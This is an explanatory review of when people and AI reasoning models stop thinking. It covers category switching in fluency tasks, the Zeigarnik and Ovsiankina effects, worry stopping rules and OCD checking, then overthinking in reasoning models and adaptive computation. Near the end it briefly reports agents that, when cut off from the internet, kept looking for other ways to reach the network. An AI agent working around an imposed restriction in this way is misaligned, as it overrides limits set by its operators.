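| Animals named before switching | Time per category, including the switch | Animals per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 seconds | 12.0 |
| 2 | 7 seconds | 17.1 |
| 3 | 10 seconds | 18.0 |
| 4 | 15 seconds | 16.0 |
| 5 | 23 seconds | 13.0 |

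Ben does best if he switches after three animals, which gives him an average of one every 3.3 seconds. The third animal takes 3 seconds, so it is worth waiting for, but the fourth would take 5. If he needed 10 seconds to think of a new category, his best average would be one animal every 5.25 seconds, and he should stay for the fourth. So when to leave depends on both how the current search is going and what else is available. Metcalfe and Kornell likewise expect people who are studying to abandon a hard item sooner if they have many easier ones to turn to.

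Hills, Jones and Todd (2012) found that people naming animals switched categories at about the times the theorem predicts, and that those who followed it more closely named more animals. But as *Comparing models of semantic fluency* recounts, Abbott, Austerweil and Griffiths showed in 2015 that the same pattern can arise without any decision to switch. They simulated a random walk through a network of related words. Such a walk tends to stay among closely linked animals for a while before moving to others, so it can look like well-timed switching.

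Even if people follow the theorem when they list animals, it would be a risky guide to solving a single problem. Each animal counts as soon as Ben names it, but half a solution may be worth nothing. On insight problems, people may also feel no progress until just before they succeed.

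## Do unfinished tasks and worries keep people thinking?

People tend to return to unfinished tasks, but they don't generally remember them better than finished ones. Worry can keep people thinking for a long time, especially when they are in a bad mood and trying to think of everything that could go wrong. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder may repeat a check because it doesn't give them the usual feeling of being done.

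### A tension that completion releases

The psychologist Kurt Lewin proposed in 1926 that forming an intention creates an inner tension, which he called a quasi-need. If Ben decides to write a letter, the pen and paper on his desk attract him until he has written it. If someone interrupts him halfway through, the tension remains, so the letter should stay on his mind and he should want to go back to it.

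Two researchers in Lewin's circle tested these predictions. Bluma Zeigarnik (1927) tested the first, reportedly after Lewin noticed that a waiter remembered orders only until the customers had paid. In her main experiment, 32 children and adults each attempted 18 to 22 varied tasks. She let them finish half and interrupted the rest. According to Simply Psychology's *Zeigarnik Effect Examples in Psychology*, each task was meant to take three to five minutes, and she interrupted people when they were most engrossed. Afterwards she asked them which tasks they remembered. By her calculation, they recalled almost twice as many interrupted tasks as completed ones, a result now called the Zeigarnik effect.

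Maria Ovsiankina (1928) tested the second prediction with 28 people and 8 to 12 tasks. After interrupting a task, she sometimes waited to see whether people would return to it on their own, and sometimes gave them something new to do and watched whether they tried to get back to the old task. The resumption rate was 91%, counting people who only showed a tendency to go back. The tendency to resume interrupted tasks is called the Ovsiankina effect.

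### Do people remember unfinished tasks better?

*Interruption, recall and resumption* (Ghibellini and Meier, 2025) pooled the experiments that followed Zeigarnik's. Across 38 publications, people recalled 0.99 interrupted tasks for every completed one. The same calculation on Zeigarnik's own data gives 1.61, although she reported 1.90.

Her figure was higher because she divided the number of interrupted tasks each person recalled by the number of completed ones, then averaged these ratios. Suppose Ana and Ben each do 16 tasks and are interrupted during eight of them. Ana recalls eight interrupted tasks and four completed ones, a ratio of 2. Ben recalls four interrupted tasks and eight completed ones, a ratio of 0.5. Between them they recalled 12 of each kind, but their ratios average 1.25, which looks like a 25% advantage for interrupted tasks. This happens because the ratio has no upper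 limit when people remember more interrupted tasks, but can't fall below zero when they remember more completed ones.

One unusual person can also distort the average ratio. If Clara recalls six interrupted tasks and one completed one, her ratio is 6, and the average for the three people rises to 2.83. If we add up everyone's tasks before dividing, the ratio is only 18/13, or 1.38.

Adding up the recalled tasks first removes about a third of the advantage that Zeigarnik reported. Her participants did recall more interrupted tasks than completed ones, but most later participants did not. Ghibellini and Meier also calculated that interrupted tasks made up an average of 49% of the tasks people recalled. They did find a small advantage for interrupted tasks in the eight publications for which they could calculate a standard effect size, but these included Zeigarnik's.

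An average near 1 could hide opposite effects in different people. In a 1953 experiment by Atkinson, people with a strong drive to achieve recalled 1.24 interrupted tasks per completed one in a competitive atmosphere. People with a weak drive had their highest ratio, 1.27, in a relaxed atmosphere. But this drive made little difference across the seven publications that measured it.

Ghibellini and Meier suggest that Zeigarnik's participants were unusually involved in their tasks because professors had great authority in the 1920s and people had fewer distractions. But when later experimenters added pressure by presenting the tasks as a test of ability, the ratio was 0.88, compared with 0.96 in neutral conditions and 1.07 in relaxed ones. Ghibellini and Meier think that pressure may stimulate some people and threaten others. This is possible, but researchers have so many personality traits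 and settings to choose from that they can easily find some combination that produces the effect by chance.

### Do people go back to unfinished tasks?

The evidence for Ovsiankina's result is better. Across 21 publications, people resumed interrupted tasks 67% of the time on average, with a range of 36% to 100%. More than a quarter of the participants came from one online experiment, in which 875 people played a puzzle game. Players saw a message that there was a network problem and that they should wait 60 seconds, but they could dismiss it and carry on, and 74% resumed the game.

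Ghibellini and Meier describe 67% as well above "the chance rate of 50%", but two possible outcomes aren't necessarily equally likely. If Ben has to wait alone for 20 minutes with only a half-finished jigsaw, he may well work on it even if someone else started it, but he may ignore it if he also has a good book. Without any tension from an unfinished task, he might pick up the jigsaw 20% of the time when he has the book and 90% when he doesn't.

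Ghibellini and Meier acknowledge that the methods vary too much to calculate a baseline easily, and they treat 67% as indicative. A better baseline would be how often people return to a task they have finished. That rate wouldn't be zero, since a 1986 experiment by Reeve and others found that people still showed interest in tasks they had completed.

Comparisons within experiments are more convincing because they don't depend on the 50% figure. People were less likely to resume a task if the alternative resembled it, as Lewin would expect if a similar task releases some of the tension. They were also less likely to resume a puzzle if they knew in advance they would be paid for taking part. In another experiment, people resumed tasks more when they would lose points for not finishing than when they would gain points for finishing. So the urge to return seems to depend on why people took up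 the task and what else is available.

People may return to an unfinished task even when they don't remember it. In 1969 Malerstein interrupted people working on a puzzle and then left them alone. Some were patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, which causes severe amnesia, and some of these patients went back to the puzzle even though they couldn't recall having worked on it. But they had 20 minutes to fill, so they may have been bored, and Malerstein admitted that his own manner or remarks might have influenced them.

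### Making a plan instead of finishing

If an open intention stays active in the mind, making a plan to finish it may be enough to quiet it. Masicampo and Baumeister (2011) tested this idea in *Consider it done!*. When they reminded people of unfulfilled goals, thoughts about those goals intruded while people were reading about something else, and words related to the goals came to mind more easily. Making specific plans for the goals eliminated these effects.

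Suppose Ben keeps thinking about his tax return when he is trying to read. He decides to fill it in at the kitchen table after breakfast on Saturday, and he can then read without thinking about it, although the return is still not done. This doesn't fit Lewin's original idea that the tension lasts until the person fulfils the intention. The intrusive thoughts seem more like reminders, which Ben no longer needs once he has decided when and how to act.

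Masicampo and Baumeister cite the Zeigarnik effect as evidence that unfulfilled goals persist in the mind, but that evidence now looks weak. However, their own experiments measured intrusive thoughts and how readily words came to mind, not how many tasks people could list. A person may remember finished and unfinished laboratory tasks equally well and still be distracted by an important goal in their own life.

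In the meta-analysis *Unfinished work tasks and work-related thoughts during off-job time*, Wendsche, Weigelt and Syrek (2026) examine whether unfinished work is linked to thoughts about work in people's time off. They also call this link the Zeigarnik effect, but Zeigarnik measured whether people remember unfinished tasks better than finished ones. Someone who thinks about a half-written report over dinner may remember last week's finished report just as well. A correlation between unfinished work and these thoughts would also leave the cause uncertain, because a heavy workload can produce both.

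### When has someone worried enough?

A plan helps less with a worry, because there may be nothing to finish. Suppose Clara lies awake thinking about what could go wrong at a job interview. She can always think of another possibility, so she needs some other way to decide that she has thought enough.

According to the mood-as-input hypothesis, she uses her mood as evidence, and what it tells her depends on her stopping rule. *An experimental investigation of the effect of negative mood* (2021) explains that people tend to take a good mood as a sign that they have made progress towards their goal, and a bad mood as a sign that they haven't. Researchers have concentrated on two rules, "as many as can" and "feel like continuing". Each rule amounts to a question that people ask themselves:

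| Question | Answer in a bad mood | Answer in a good mood |
|---|---|---|
| Have I thought of as many things as I can? | No, so continue | Yes, so stop |
| Do I feel like continuing? | No, so stop | Yes, so continue |

Startup and Davey, in *Mood-as-input and catastrophic worrying*, tested the idea in three experiments using a catastrophising interview. The interviewer asks what worries someone about a topic, then what worries them about that answer, and so on. The researchers count the steps the person produces before stopping.

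In the first experiment, people produced more steps after the researchers put them in a bad mood. They also did so in a similar task about something positive, where gloomy thoughts should not have helped, which suggests that the bad mood did more than bring bad possibilities to mind. In the second, the number of items that worriers listed depended on which stopping rule the researchers gave them. In the third, changing the rule for catastrophising affected worriers and non-worriers differently.

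Later work tested specific moods. A thesis by Meeten found that people in each induced negative mood worried longer under the "as many as can" rule than under the "feel like continuing" rule. People in a happy mood worried longer under the "feel like continuing" rule. This reversal is hard to explain if bad moods simply make people persist. *Mood as Input and Perseverative Worrying* also reports that a negative mood combined with the "as many as can" rule prolonged worrying.

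If people use their mood as evidence, they should give it less weight when they know that it comes from something irrelevant, such as a sad film. Meeten tried to change what angry participants thought had caused their anger. This had no effect on how long they persisted, but it had also barely changed their explanations for the anger, so it was a weak test of the hypothesis.

Outside the laboratory, nobody gives worriers a rule for when to stop. In *The use of "as many as can" versus "feel like continuing"*, Davey, Startup and colleagues found that people who reported using the "as many as can" rule tended to worry more in general and persisted longer in catastrophising tasks. Using the "feel like continuing" rule was unrelated to worry. These are correlations, so the rule may cause the worrying, or anxious people may adopt it because they believe worrying protects them.

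The hypothesis also has to explain why people ever stop worrying. Davey, Eldridge and colleagues found in *An analysis of changes in mood and stop rule use* that worriers' moods tended to get worse during the interview. If Clara keeps asking whether she has thought of everything, her worsening mood should make her continue. But participants in a second experiment moved away from the "as many as can" rule between the start and end of the interview. So Clara may stop without feeling that she has covered everything, because she no longer requires it. People solving a problem can also come to need less confidence in their answer as they work, but worriers seem to change the question they are asking, not just how sure they need to be.

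### A missing feeling of completion

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) can feel compelled to wash their hands or check a lock again and again, even when they think this is excessive. This may be because they react too strongly to possible danger, or because washing or checking fails to calm them. The psychologist Graham Reed found that most patients described the second problem, and he concluded that "they lack something to make them stop."

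*Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder as a Disturbance of Security Motivation* (Szechtman and Woody, 2004) proposed that people with the disorder lack a feeling that they have done enough. Szechtman and Woody call this a "feeling of knowing", but "feeling of completion" is clearer because the first term can also mean the sense that an answer is in memory. They argue that people have a motivational system for dealing with possible threats, such as disease or intruders. A person can see when they have finished a letter, but they can't see that there are no germs on their hands. Since they can't tell from their surroundings that they are safe, washing has to produce the feeling that they have done enough. If this feeling is weak or missing, they keep washing.

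Woody, Lewis and colleagues (2005), in *Induction of compulsive-like washing by blocking the feeling of knowing*, tried to remove the feeling in people who were not patients. They hypnotised 149 people, 91 of them highly responsive to hypnosis and 58 not. Some imagined touching something disgusting and contaminated, while others imagined relaxing. The experimenter then told half that washing their hands would bring little or no satisfaction, and told the rest that it would feel normal.

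The suggestion made people wash for about 20 seconds longer, but only if they were highly responsive to hypnosis and had imagined contamination. If people had merely taken the suggestion as a hint to keep washing, the less responsive ones should have washed for longer too. But the researchers left out three outliers, who washed for about four to five minutes. All three had imagined contamination and received the suggestion, and one was not very responsive to hypnosis, so this argument is not conclusive.

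### Do patients have trouble starting or stopping?

*When Too Much Is Not Enough* (Hinds, Woody and colleagues, 2012) compared 57 people who had washing compulsions with 57 people without the disorder. Participants put a hand in a bin of foam beads, dry nappies or wet nappies for two minutes. They then washed for up to 30 seconds, and later for as long as they liked. The researchers tracked how much each person's heart rate varied with their breathing. This variation decreases when people become alert to a possible threat.

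Patients and controls reacted about equally to the nappies, so the patients did not seem more sensitive to the threat. But the 30-second wash calmed the patients less than the controls. When they could wash freely, the patients washed much longer than the controls, and the difference in heart activity was no longer significant. The patients were still less satisfied with their washing.

This last result complicates the theory, because the patients stopped washing even though they felt less satisfied than the controls. Hinds and colleagues suggest that there are two stop signals, an immediate one that ends the washing and a slower one that prevents the urge from returning. They proposed this to explain an unexpected result, so it still needs to be tested separately.

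*In the Wake of a Possible Mistake* (Hinds, Woody and colleagues, 2015) studied checking more directly. Participants sorted pills into a weekly pillbox, supposedly to test a new system for organising medicines. The experimenter then told them that people often made mistakes without noticing, and that these could be dangerous or even fatal for cancer patients. Participants had 90 seconds to compare their work with a correctly filled box, and could later check again for as long as they liked.

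The researchers first tried the procedure on people without OCD. The warning made them less confident, and checking made them extremely confident again. People who had to sit for 90 seconds without checking remained unsure until they could check. Sorting sweets without a warning did not have the same effect, so the possibility of harm seems to have mattered.

A second experiment compared patients who mainly checked, patients who mainly washed and people without OCD:

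| Group | People | Time checking in the first 90 seconds | Time checking later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No OCD | 8 | 60 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Mainly washing compulsions | 7 | 66 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Mainly checking compulsions | 8 | 80 seconds | 61 seconds |

After the first check, the patients with checking compulsions were still unsure that they had sorted the pills correctly, even though they had spent longer comparing them with the correct answer. The other two groups were extremely confident. By contrast, in the 2012 experiments by Hinds and colleagues, washing calmed 13 patients with checking compulsions about as well as it calmed people without OCD. So the problem may be specific to the kind of danger each patient worries about. But the groups in the pill experiment were tiny, and the patients who checked also had more severe symptoms overall than those who washed. Hinds and colleagues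 call the pill experiment a "point-of-principle" demonstration.

### Does checking cause the doubt?

Even if a feeling of completion is missing, checking may have caused its absence rather than the other way around. *What Checkers Actually Check* describes experiments by van den Hout and Kindt in which healthy people had to check something repeatedly. Their memories of it became less vivid and detailed, and they trusted those memories less. If Clara checks her front door ten times, she may find it harder to picture the last check, and the vagueness could make her want to check again. This could keep a compulsion going whether or not a missing feeling started it.

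Studies of confidence offer some support for the theory. In their meta-analysis of 19 studies, *Are people with obsessive-compulsive disorder under-confident in their memory and perception?*, Dar, Sarna and colleagues (2022) found that people with OCD performed worse than controls on memory and perception tasks, but that their confidence was reduced even more than their performance. *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry*, a review, notes that not every study finds low confidence in OCD, but also reports that patients' confidence falls as they repeat a check.

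Low confidence may not explain all the checking. In *Excessive Checking in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, 31 patients and 29 healthy people did a task in which they could check images before deciding. The patients were about as accurate as the healthy people (82% versus 80%). They checked nearly twice as much on average, although their confidence ratings were only slightly lower (3.08 versus 3.27). The patients may also have needed to be surer before they decided, which would be a difference in their criterion as well as their signal.

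Some researchers explain the same behaviour by what people believe about their actions. *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control* presents a computer model in which simulated agents wash their hands to avoid illness. The compulsive agents underestimated how well washing worked, and this was the only core belief that differed from the other agents' beliefs. If Clara thinks each wash removes only a few germs, it makes sense for her to wash several times. The two explanations are hard to tell apart with existing experiments, because either a missing feeling or a mistaken belief could make a 30-second wash less calming.

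Taylor, McKay and Abramowitz (2005) had already argued, in *Is Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder a Disturbance of Security Motivation?*, that the theory relied on a selective reading of the evidence, left many features of OCD unexplained and did not distinguish the disorder from generalised anxiety. They also argued that earlier research had refuted some of its predictions and that others were too vague to test. Hinds and colleagues later tested one clear prediction, that patients would have trouble calming down after a threat but would not react more strongly to it. Their experiments didn't show that a single fault explains a disorder with such varied symptoms.

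An outside signal might replace a missing feeling of completion. *A Multimodal Treatment Approach* describes a treatment in which patients could check once, and the spoken word "END" was then their signal to stop, even if they still felt doubt. But this case report had no comparison group, and the treatment also included magnetic brain stimulation, so the report can't show whether the word itself helped.

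### Who chose when to stop?

In Zeigarnik's and Ovsiankina's experiments, the experimenter decided when people stopped, so the results concern what happens after people leave a task, not how they choose when to leave it. Participants in the worry and checking experiments had some choice, but they faced possible dangers they could never completely rule out. With most problems, by contrast, a person can eventually reach an answer and test it.

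Unfinished tasks could still affect when people stop. If Ben expects a half-finished crossword to bother him all evening, he has a reason to keep working on it even when he is making little progress. He has less reason if he can note where he got to and decide when to return. Researchers could test this by letting people leave a difficult problem whenever they like, and allowing only half of them to write a plan for returning to it. If the people with plans left sooner, it would show that planning affects when people stop as well as what they think about afterwards.

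## Do reasoning models think too long?

Reasoning models often keep thinking long after they could have given the same answer. In 2026 tests of openly available models, roughly 40% to 90% of the reasoning came after that point, depending on the model, the problems and how that point was defined. Most of this extra reasoning uses tokens without changing the answer, but sometimes it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. On hard problems, models also drop promising ideas too soon.

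### Cutting a trace at every step

To find out how much of a reasoning trace was useful, researchers cut it off at successive points, force the model to answer at each one, as Brown and colleagues did, and check whether each answer is right.

Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but 6 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. The model writes a trace of 1,000 tokens, and we force an answer after every 100:

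| Tokens kept | Forced answer | What the model has just done |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | Counted the multiples of 3 |
| 200 | 53 | Added the multiples of 5 |
| 300 | 47 | Subtracted the 6 numbers it had counted twice |
| 400 to 600 | 48 | Recounted those numbers and missed one |
| 700 to 1,000 | 47 | Listed them all and found 6 again |

The right answer first appears after 300 of the trace's 1,000 tokens, so by one measure 70% of the trace was unnecessary. But the model doesn't settle on that answer until 700 tokens, so by another measure only 30% was unnecessary. Switching to a wrong answer in between did no lasting harm, because the trace ends with the right one. If the model had stopped at 600 tokens, while its answer was still wrong, this would have been harmful overthinking.

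A forced answer shows what the model can answer at that point, which may be more than it has worked out in the trace. The model might have guessed the right answer or been able to give it without any reasoning.

### From "2+3" to the 2026 measurements

In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, one of the first reports of overthinking, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, to add 2 and 3. The model reached 5 after 39 tokens but wrote 901 tokens in total, arriving at the answer 13 times. It counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction, and converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals.

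Chen and colleagues also tested this model and DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of mathematics problems. In more than 92% of the cases where a model reached the right answer, its first solution was already right. The second solution often repeated the method of the first, as Clara did when she added the prices again. Both models also produced more solutions per problem for easy problems than for hard ones, although they used more tokens on the hard ones.

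Three studies from 2026 measured the excess more systematically, each defining it differently. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino et al., 2026) found that five models wrote 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after reaching their final answer.

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces from six models about every 256 tokens and sampled 16 answers at each cut. The problems were in contest mathematics, graduate-level science and programming. On average, accuracy first peaked 36% of the way through a trace. The peak came earliest for Qwen3-30B, at 26%, and latest for GPT-OSS-20B, at 59%.

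In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) took only reasoning traces that ended with the right answer and checked how early the model could first have given it. In four models, 61% to 93% of the steps came after that point. Even on the hardest contest problems, the share was 46% to 85%.

These last figures are high partly because many of the problems were easy for the models. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the first step alone was enough in at least half of the traces. The first step rarely contains a solution, so the model could probably have answered many of these problems without writing out any reasoning. When Zhai and colleagues gave the same partial traces to GPT-4o-mini, a model that doesn't reason at length, the redundant share fell to between 31% and 60%.

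### When further thinking does harm

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, distinguish overthinking that only wastes tokens from harmful overthinking, which turns a right answer into a wrong one. They made five models that reason about images give an answer after every reasoning step. On average, the models reached the right answer but ended with a wrong one on about 10% of questions. These errors came mostly from misreading images and faulty logic, and seldom from arithmetic. Asked what would decline if gulls disappeared, one model correctly answered krill, then switched to herring, although it had just explained that herring would increase.

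The same test showed a larger gap in text-only models. On a 2025 mathematics contest, Qwen3 ended with the right answer 58% of the time, but the right answer appeared somewhere in 92% of its traces. The second figure may overstate how many problems Qwen3 had solved, because its traces averaged more than 370 steps. That gave it hundreds of chances to produce the right answer by luck, and one success was enough to count.

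Caldarella and colleagues argue against luck as an explanation because harmful overthinking in the image models was more common on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing is easier. That is some evidence, but the open questions may also have been harder.

Guan and colleagues reduced the role of luck by sampling 16 answers at each cut. Accuracy still fell by 9.0 percentage points on average between the best cut and the end of the trace. The fall was 1.8 points on MATH-500, a set of contest problems, and 17.0 points on a set of multiple-choice science questions.

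Some of this fall may also be chance, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to be partly luck. Suppose a model gives the right answer half the time wherever we cut the trace, so more thinking makes no difference. With 30 cuts and 16 answers at each, we should expect the best cut to have about 12 right answers, or 75%. Accuracy would then seem to fall by 25 points by the end. This effect is largest when the model is right about half the time and nearly disappears when it is almost always right, which may help explain why the fall was so small on MATH-500.

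### How stopping early can raise the harmful rate

If harmful overthinking comes from thinking too long, stopping sooner should reduce it. Caldarella and colleagues tried ending each trace once the forced answer had stayed the same for several steps:

| Stop when the answer has held for | Average steps | Accuracy | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 17.2 | 66.5% | 10.1% |
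| 5 steps | 8.9 | 64.3% | 18.4% |
| 2 steps | 5.1 | 63.2% | 14.1% |

Traces became much shorter, but harmful overthinking became more common. One possible reason is that stopping can prevent the model from correcting a wrong answer. In the invented trace above, the forced answer is 48, which is wrong, at three cuts in a row. A rule that stops after three matching answers would end the trace there, after 600 tokens. The right answer had already appeared at 300 tokens, so the trace would count as harmful overthinking, although the model would have corrected itself if it had continued.

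But this can't explain the whole increase. Any trace that becomes harmful in this way would otherwise have ended with the right answer, so accuracy should fall by at least as much as the harmful rate rises. With the five-step rule, the harmful rate rose by 8.3 points, but accuracy fell by only 2.2 points. So the runs with and without early stopping probably also differed in some other way.

### How often do models really lose a right answer?

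Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) tested this more directly in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. They compared the chance that the model's current answer at a given point in a trace is right with the chance that its final answer will be right if it continues. Stopping improves accuracy only when the current answer is more likely to be right.

The researchers took 379 points in reasoning traces where a small version of DeepSeek-R1 had the right answer to a MATH-500 problem. They chose the points without regard to how the trace ended, and let the model continue four times from each. It lost the right answer in 3.6% of continuations on average, and kept it in all four continuations at 348 of the 379 points. The losses were concentrated in a few problems. In a separate check, a rule that always stopped at the best moment would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points for this model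 and 2.5 for a larger one.

Zhou and colleagues also explain why longer reasoning can look more harmful than it is. Researchers often plot accuracy among the traces still running at each length, and it tends to fall as length increases. Suppose four traces are running at 2,000 tokens and three of them have the right answer. Two of those three then finish, leaving one right and one wrong. Accuracy has fallen from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed.

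In six models, answers in the traces still running held steady or improved as the traces got longer. In the 7B version of DeepSeek-R1, for example, they improved by 20.0 points between about 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. The curve still fell because correct traces finished and dropped out of the average, which lowered the average by 24.4 points.

The same effect may explain other alarming figures. Caldarella and colleagues report that about 100 steps after a model first reaches the right answer, its chance of still being right has dropped to about 20%, but only unusually long traces last that many steps. Zhai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 was right in 93% of its fairly short traces and 44% of its longest tenth. They limited traces to 8,192 tokens, so some of the longest may have been cut off before the model could answer.

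However, Zhou and colleagues tested only models with at most 8 billion parameters, and only on mathematics. Guan and colleagues found larger drops on science and programming questions, which suggests that models may lose right answers more often outside mathematics, even after allowing for luck.

### Dropping a good idea too soon

A model can produce a long trace and still think too little about any one idea, a problem called underthinking. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) examined how QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 moved between ideas on difficult mathematics problems. The models often used the word "alternatively" when they switched, and they switched more often in wrong answers. *SmartSwitch* (2025) also reports more frequent underthinking in wrong answers, as well as on harder problems.

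These correlations don't prove that switching causes the errors, because a model that can't solve a problem will try more ideas. But they do show that length is a poor guide to underthinking, since a model can abandon the right approach after 80 tokens and then write 8,000 more.

How much thinking is too much also depends on how hard the problem is. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that overthinking began at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems but 8,000 on hard ones. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) tests for overthinking with easy questions and for underthinking with hard ones. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so a high score on one part can't make up for a low score on the other. GPT-4o, which writes no reasoning trace, scored 95.3 on the easy part and 9.8 on the hard part, for an overall score of 17.8.

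### Questions that have no answer

Suppose someone asks how much a ball costs if a bat costs $1 more than the ball, but forgets to give the total price. Nobody can work out the answer, so the sensible response is to point out that the total is missing.

*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) tested models on questions that lacked information needed to answer them. Reasoning models wrote two to four times as many tokens as on complete questions, repeatedly going back over the question and guessing what the user might have meant. Models without reasoning training gave shorter answers and identified what was missing more quickly.

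The reasoning models often wrote early in the trace that something was missing, but then kept reasoning. In Nelson and Narens's terms, monitoring had produced the right signal, but control had failed to act on it. This differs from Ana's error on the bat-and-ball problem, where the signal was misleading. The test dates from April 2025, so it doesn't show how the models of late 2026 behave.

### Tasks on which more reasoning lowers accuracy

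*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tests when longer reasoning makes models less accurate. In one task, a model reads that it has an apple and an orange, then some irrelevant statistics or code, and has to say how many fruits it has. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right without reasoning, but when it reasoned at length, its accuracy fell to around 85–90% with statistics and about 80% with code.

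In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to study hours, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Giving it a few examples of real students and their grades largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues studied reasoning length in two ways. They asked models to think more or less, which shows fairly directly what extra reasoning does. They also sampled five responses to the same question and ranked them by length. On logic puzzles, accuracy fell more consistently with length under the second method. This is weaker evidence, since a response may be long because the model has already gone wrong. The researchers found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, so these results show that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy, but not that it usually does.

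Tests from November 2026 give mixed results. *CaveBench* (2026) compared low and high reasoning effort on 200 questions about physical reasoning from images. Higher effort raised the score of one model, Sol, from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. Sol's score also fell on one type of apparatus, from 70% to 50%, but each type had only ten questions, so the drop was two questions.

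Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, varied Kimi-K3's effort setting on longer tasks like fixing software and handling customer requests. Going from low to high effort raised its success rate from 69.7% to 78.4%. Going from high to maximum used another 0.8 million tokens without a measurable gain, and 81% of those tokens went to tasks whose outcome stayed the same. Kimi-K3 was the only one of their six models whose full reasoning was visible. For most leading models, outsiders can change the effort setting but can't cut the reasoning short to see when the answer appeared.

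### Why do models keep going?

One likely cause is that developers often train reasoning models by rewarding right answers without penalizing length. Zhai and colleagues describe this with a simple model in which solving a problem takes K successful moves and each attempt succeeds with probability p. The reward is 1 if the thinker has made K successful moves when it stops, and 0 otherwise. They conclude that no strategy with a finite average length can be the best, so the reward always favours more reasoning.

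This conclusion holds only if the thinker can't tell when it has succeeded. Suppose it needs one successful move and each attempt works half the time. If it can recognise success, it stops as soon as a move works. It then needs two attempts on average and always earns the reward, so thinking for longer can't help. If it can't recognise success, it has a 50% chance of being right after one attempt, 75% after two and 87.5% after three, so another attempt always improves its chance. If each attempt took 0.02 off a reward of 1, this thinker should stop after five, because a sixth would raise its expected reward by only 0.016.

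So this kind of reward pushes a model towards endless reasoning only when its monitoring is imperfect. Even with perfect monitoring, the reward gives the model no reason to stop once it has succeeded. The theory also assumes that successful moves are never lost, so it can't explain harmful overthinking.

Models can also learn to reason at length from examples. One of the models that Zhai and colleagues tested was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, and 61% to 68% of its steps were redundant. This fits Brown and colleagues' analysis of how a model trained on long examples learns to continue.

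Models can also think too long when an easy question resembles a hard one. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that looked like famous paradoxes. In one, they mentioned the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models often recognised the paradox and tried to apply its complicated solution. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added irrelevant material, apparently because this made the paradox harder to recognise.

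Much of the extra text is checking. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) found that longer traces tended to contain more checking relative to the steps that supported the solution (correlation 0.53). Some of the extra text is repetition. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović and Patel, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 kept returning to problem framings it had already explored, which made it harder to find new ones.

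### Is it waste if the check might have found something?

A model can't know in advance which checks will find a mistake, even though those that find none look redundant afterwards. Suppose a model's first answer is right on 95 of 100 problems. It then spends 200 tokens checking each answer and corrects four of the five mistakes. A cutting test would count all 95 checks of right answers as redundant. Yet checking raises accuracy from 95% to 99%, using 5,000 tokens for each extra right answer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how valuable a right answer is, not on how many checks found nothing.

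Continued reasoning can repair mistakes. Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence into a model's reasoning trace at 90 points where it had the right answer. The sentence announced an error and gave a wrong answer. The model was right only 32% of the time when forced to answer immediately, but 94% of the time when allowed to continue.

Zeng and colleagues separate two kinds of waste to try to account for hindsight. Strict waste includes repeating information, looking up the same thing twice and adding filler. Detours are explorations that seemed reasonable at the time but led nowhere, and they made up most of the waste in almost all the models.

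The researchers also tested whether a judge could spot waste without knowing how the task would turn out. While Kimi-K3 worked, another model read its reasoning so far and deleted repetition and filler. On software tasks, this removed 41% of the reasoning, and the success rate was 89.5%, compared with 89.0% when nothing was deleted. On a second set of tasks, it removed 46%, and success fell from 65.0% to 62.3%. Deleting all of the reasoning lowered success to 73.0% on the software tasks and 56.0% on the second set.

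So a large part of the reasoning was unnecessary for choosing the next action, and the judge could identify that part at the time. But the judge only deleted text that Kimi-K3 had already written. Repeating a fact may have helped the model write the useful sentences that followed, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have reasoned equally well without the repetition.

Judging steps one at a time can also miss waste. When Zeng and colleagues cut off the agents' internet access, the agents kept retrying installations and looking for other ways to reach the network. They wrote much more than before, but the measured share of waste fell because the judge rated many individual retries as reasonable.

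## How can a model learn how much to compute?

A model can learn how much to compute if its training penalises extra steps, favours short solutions that work, or teaches it to estimate its confidence in an answer. Researchers first tried this on small networks that process an input repeatedly before answering, and they now apply it to the written reasoning of language models. The best recent methods shorten reasoning by roughly 10% to 50% with little or no loss of accuracy. Penalising length is the riskiest approach, because a penalty that shortens reasoning on easy problems can also make a model stop too soon on hard ones.

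### A charge for every step

An ordinary neural network does the same amount of calculation for every input of a given size, however hard the problem is. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) let a network update its internal state several times before moving on. After each update, an extra output called the halting unit produces a number between 0 and 1. The network adds up these numbers and stops when the total reaches 0.99.

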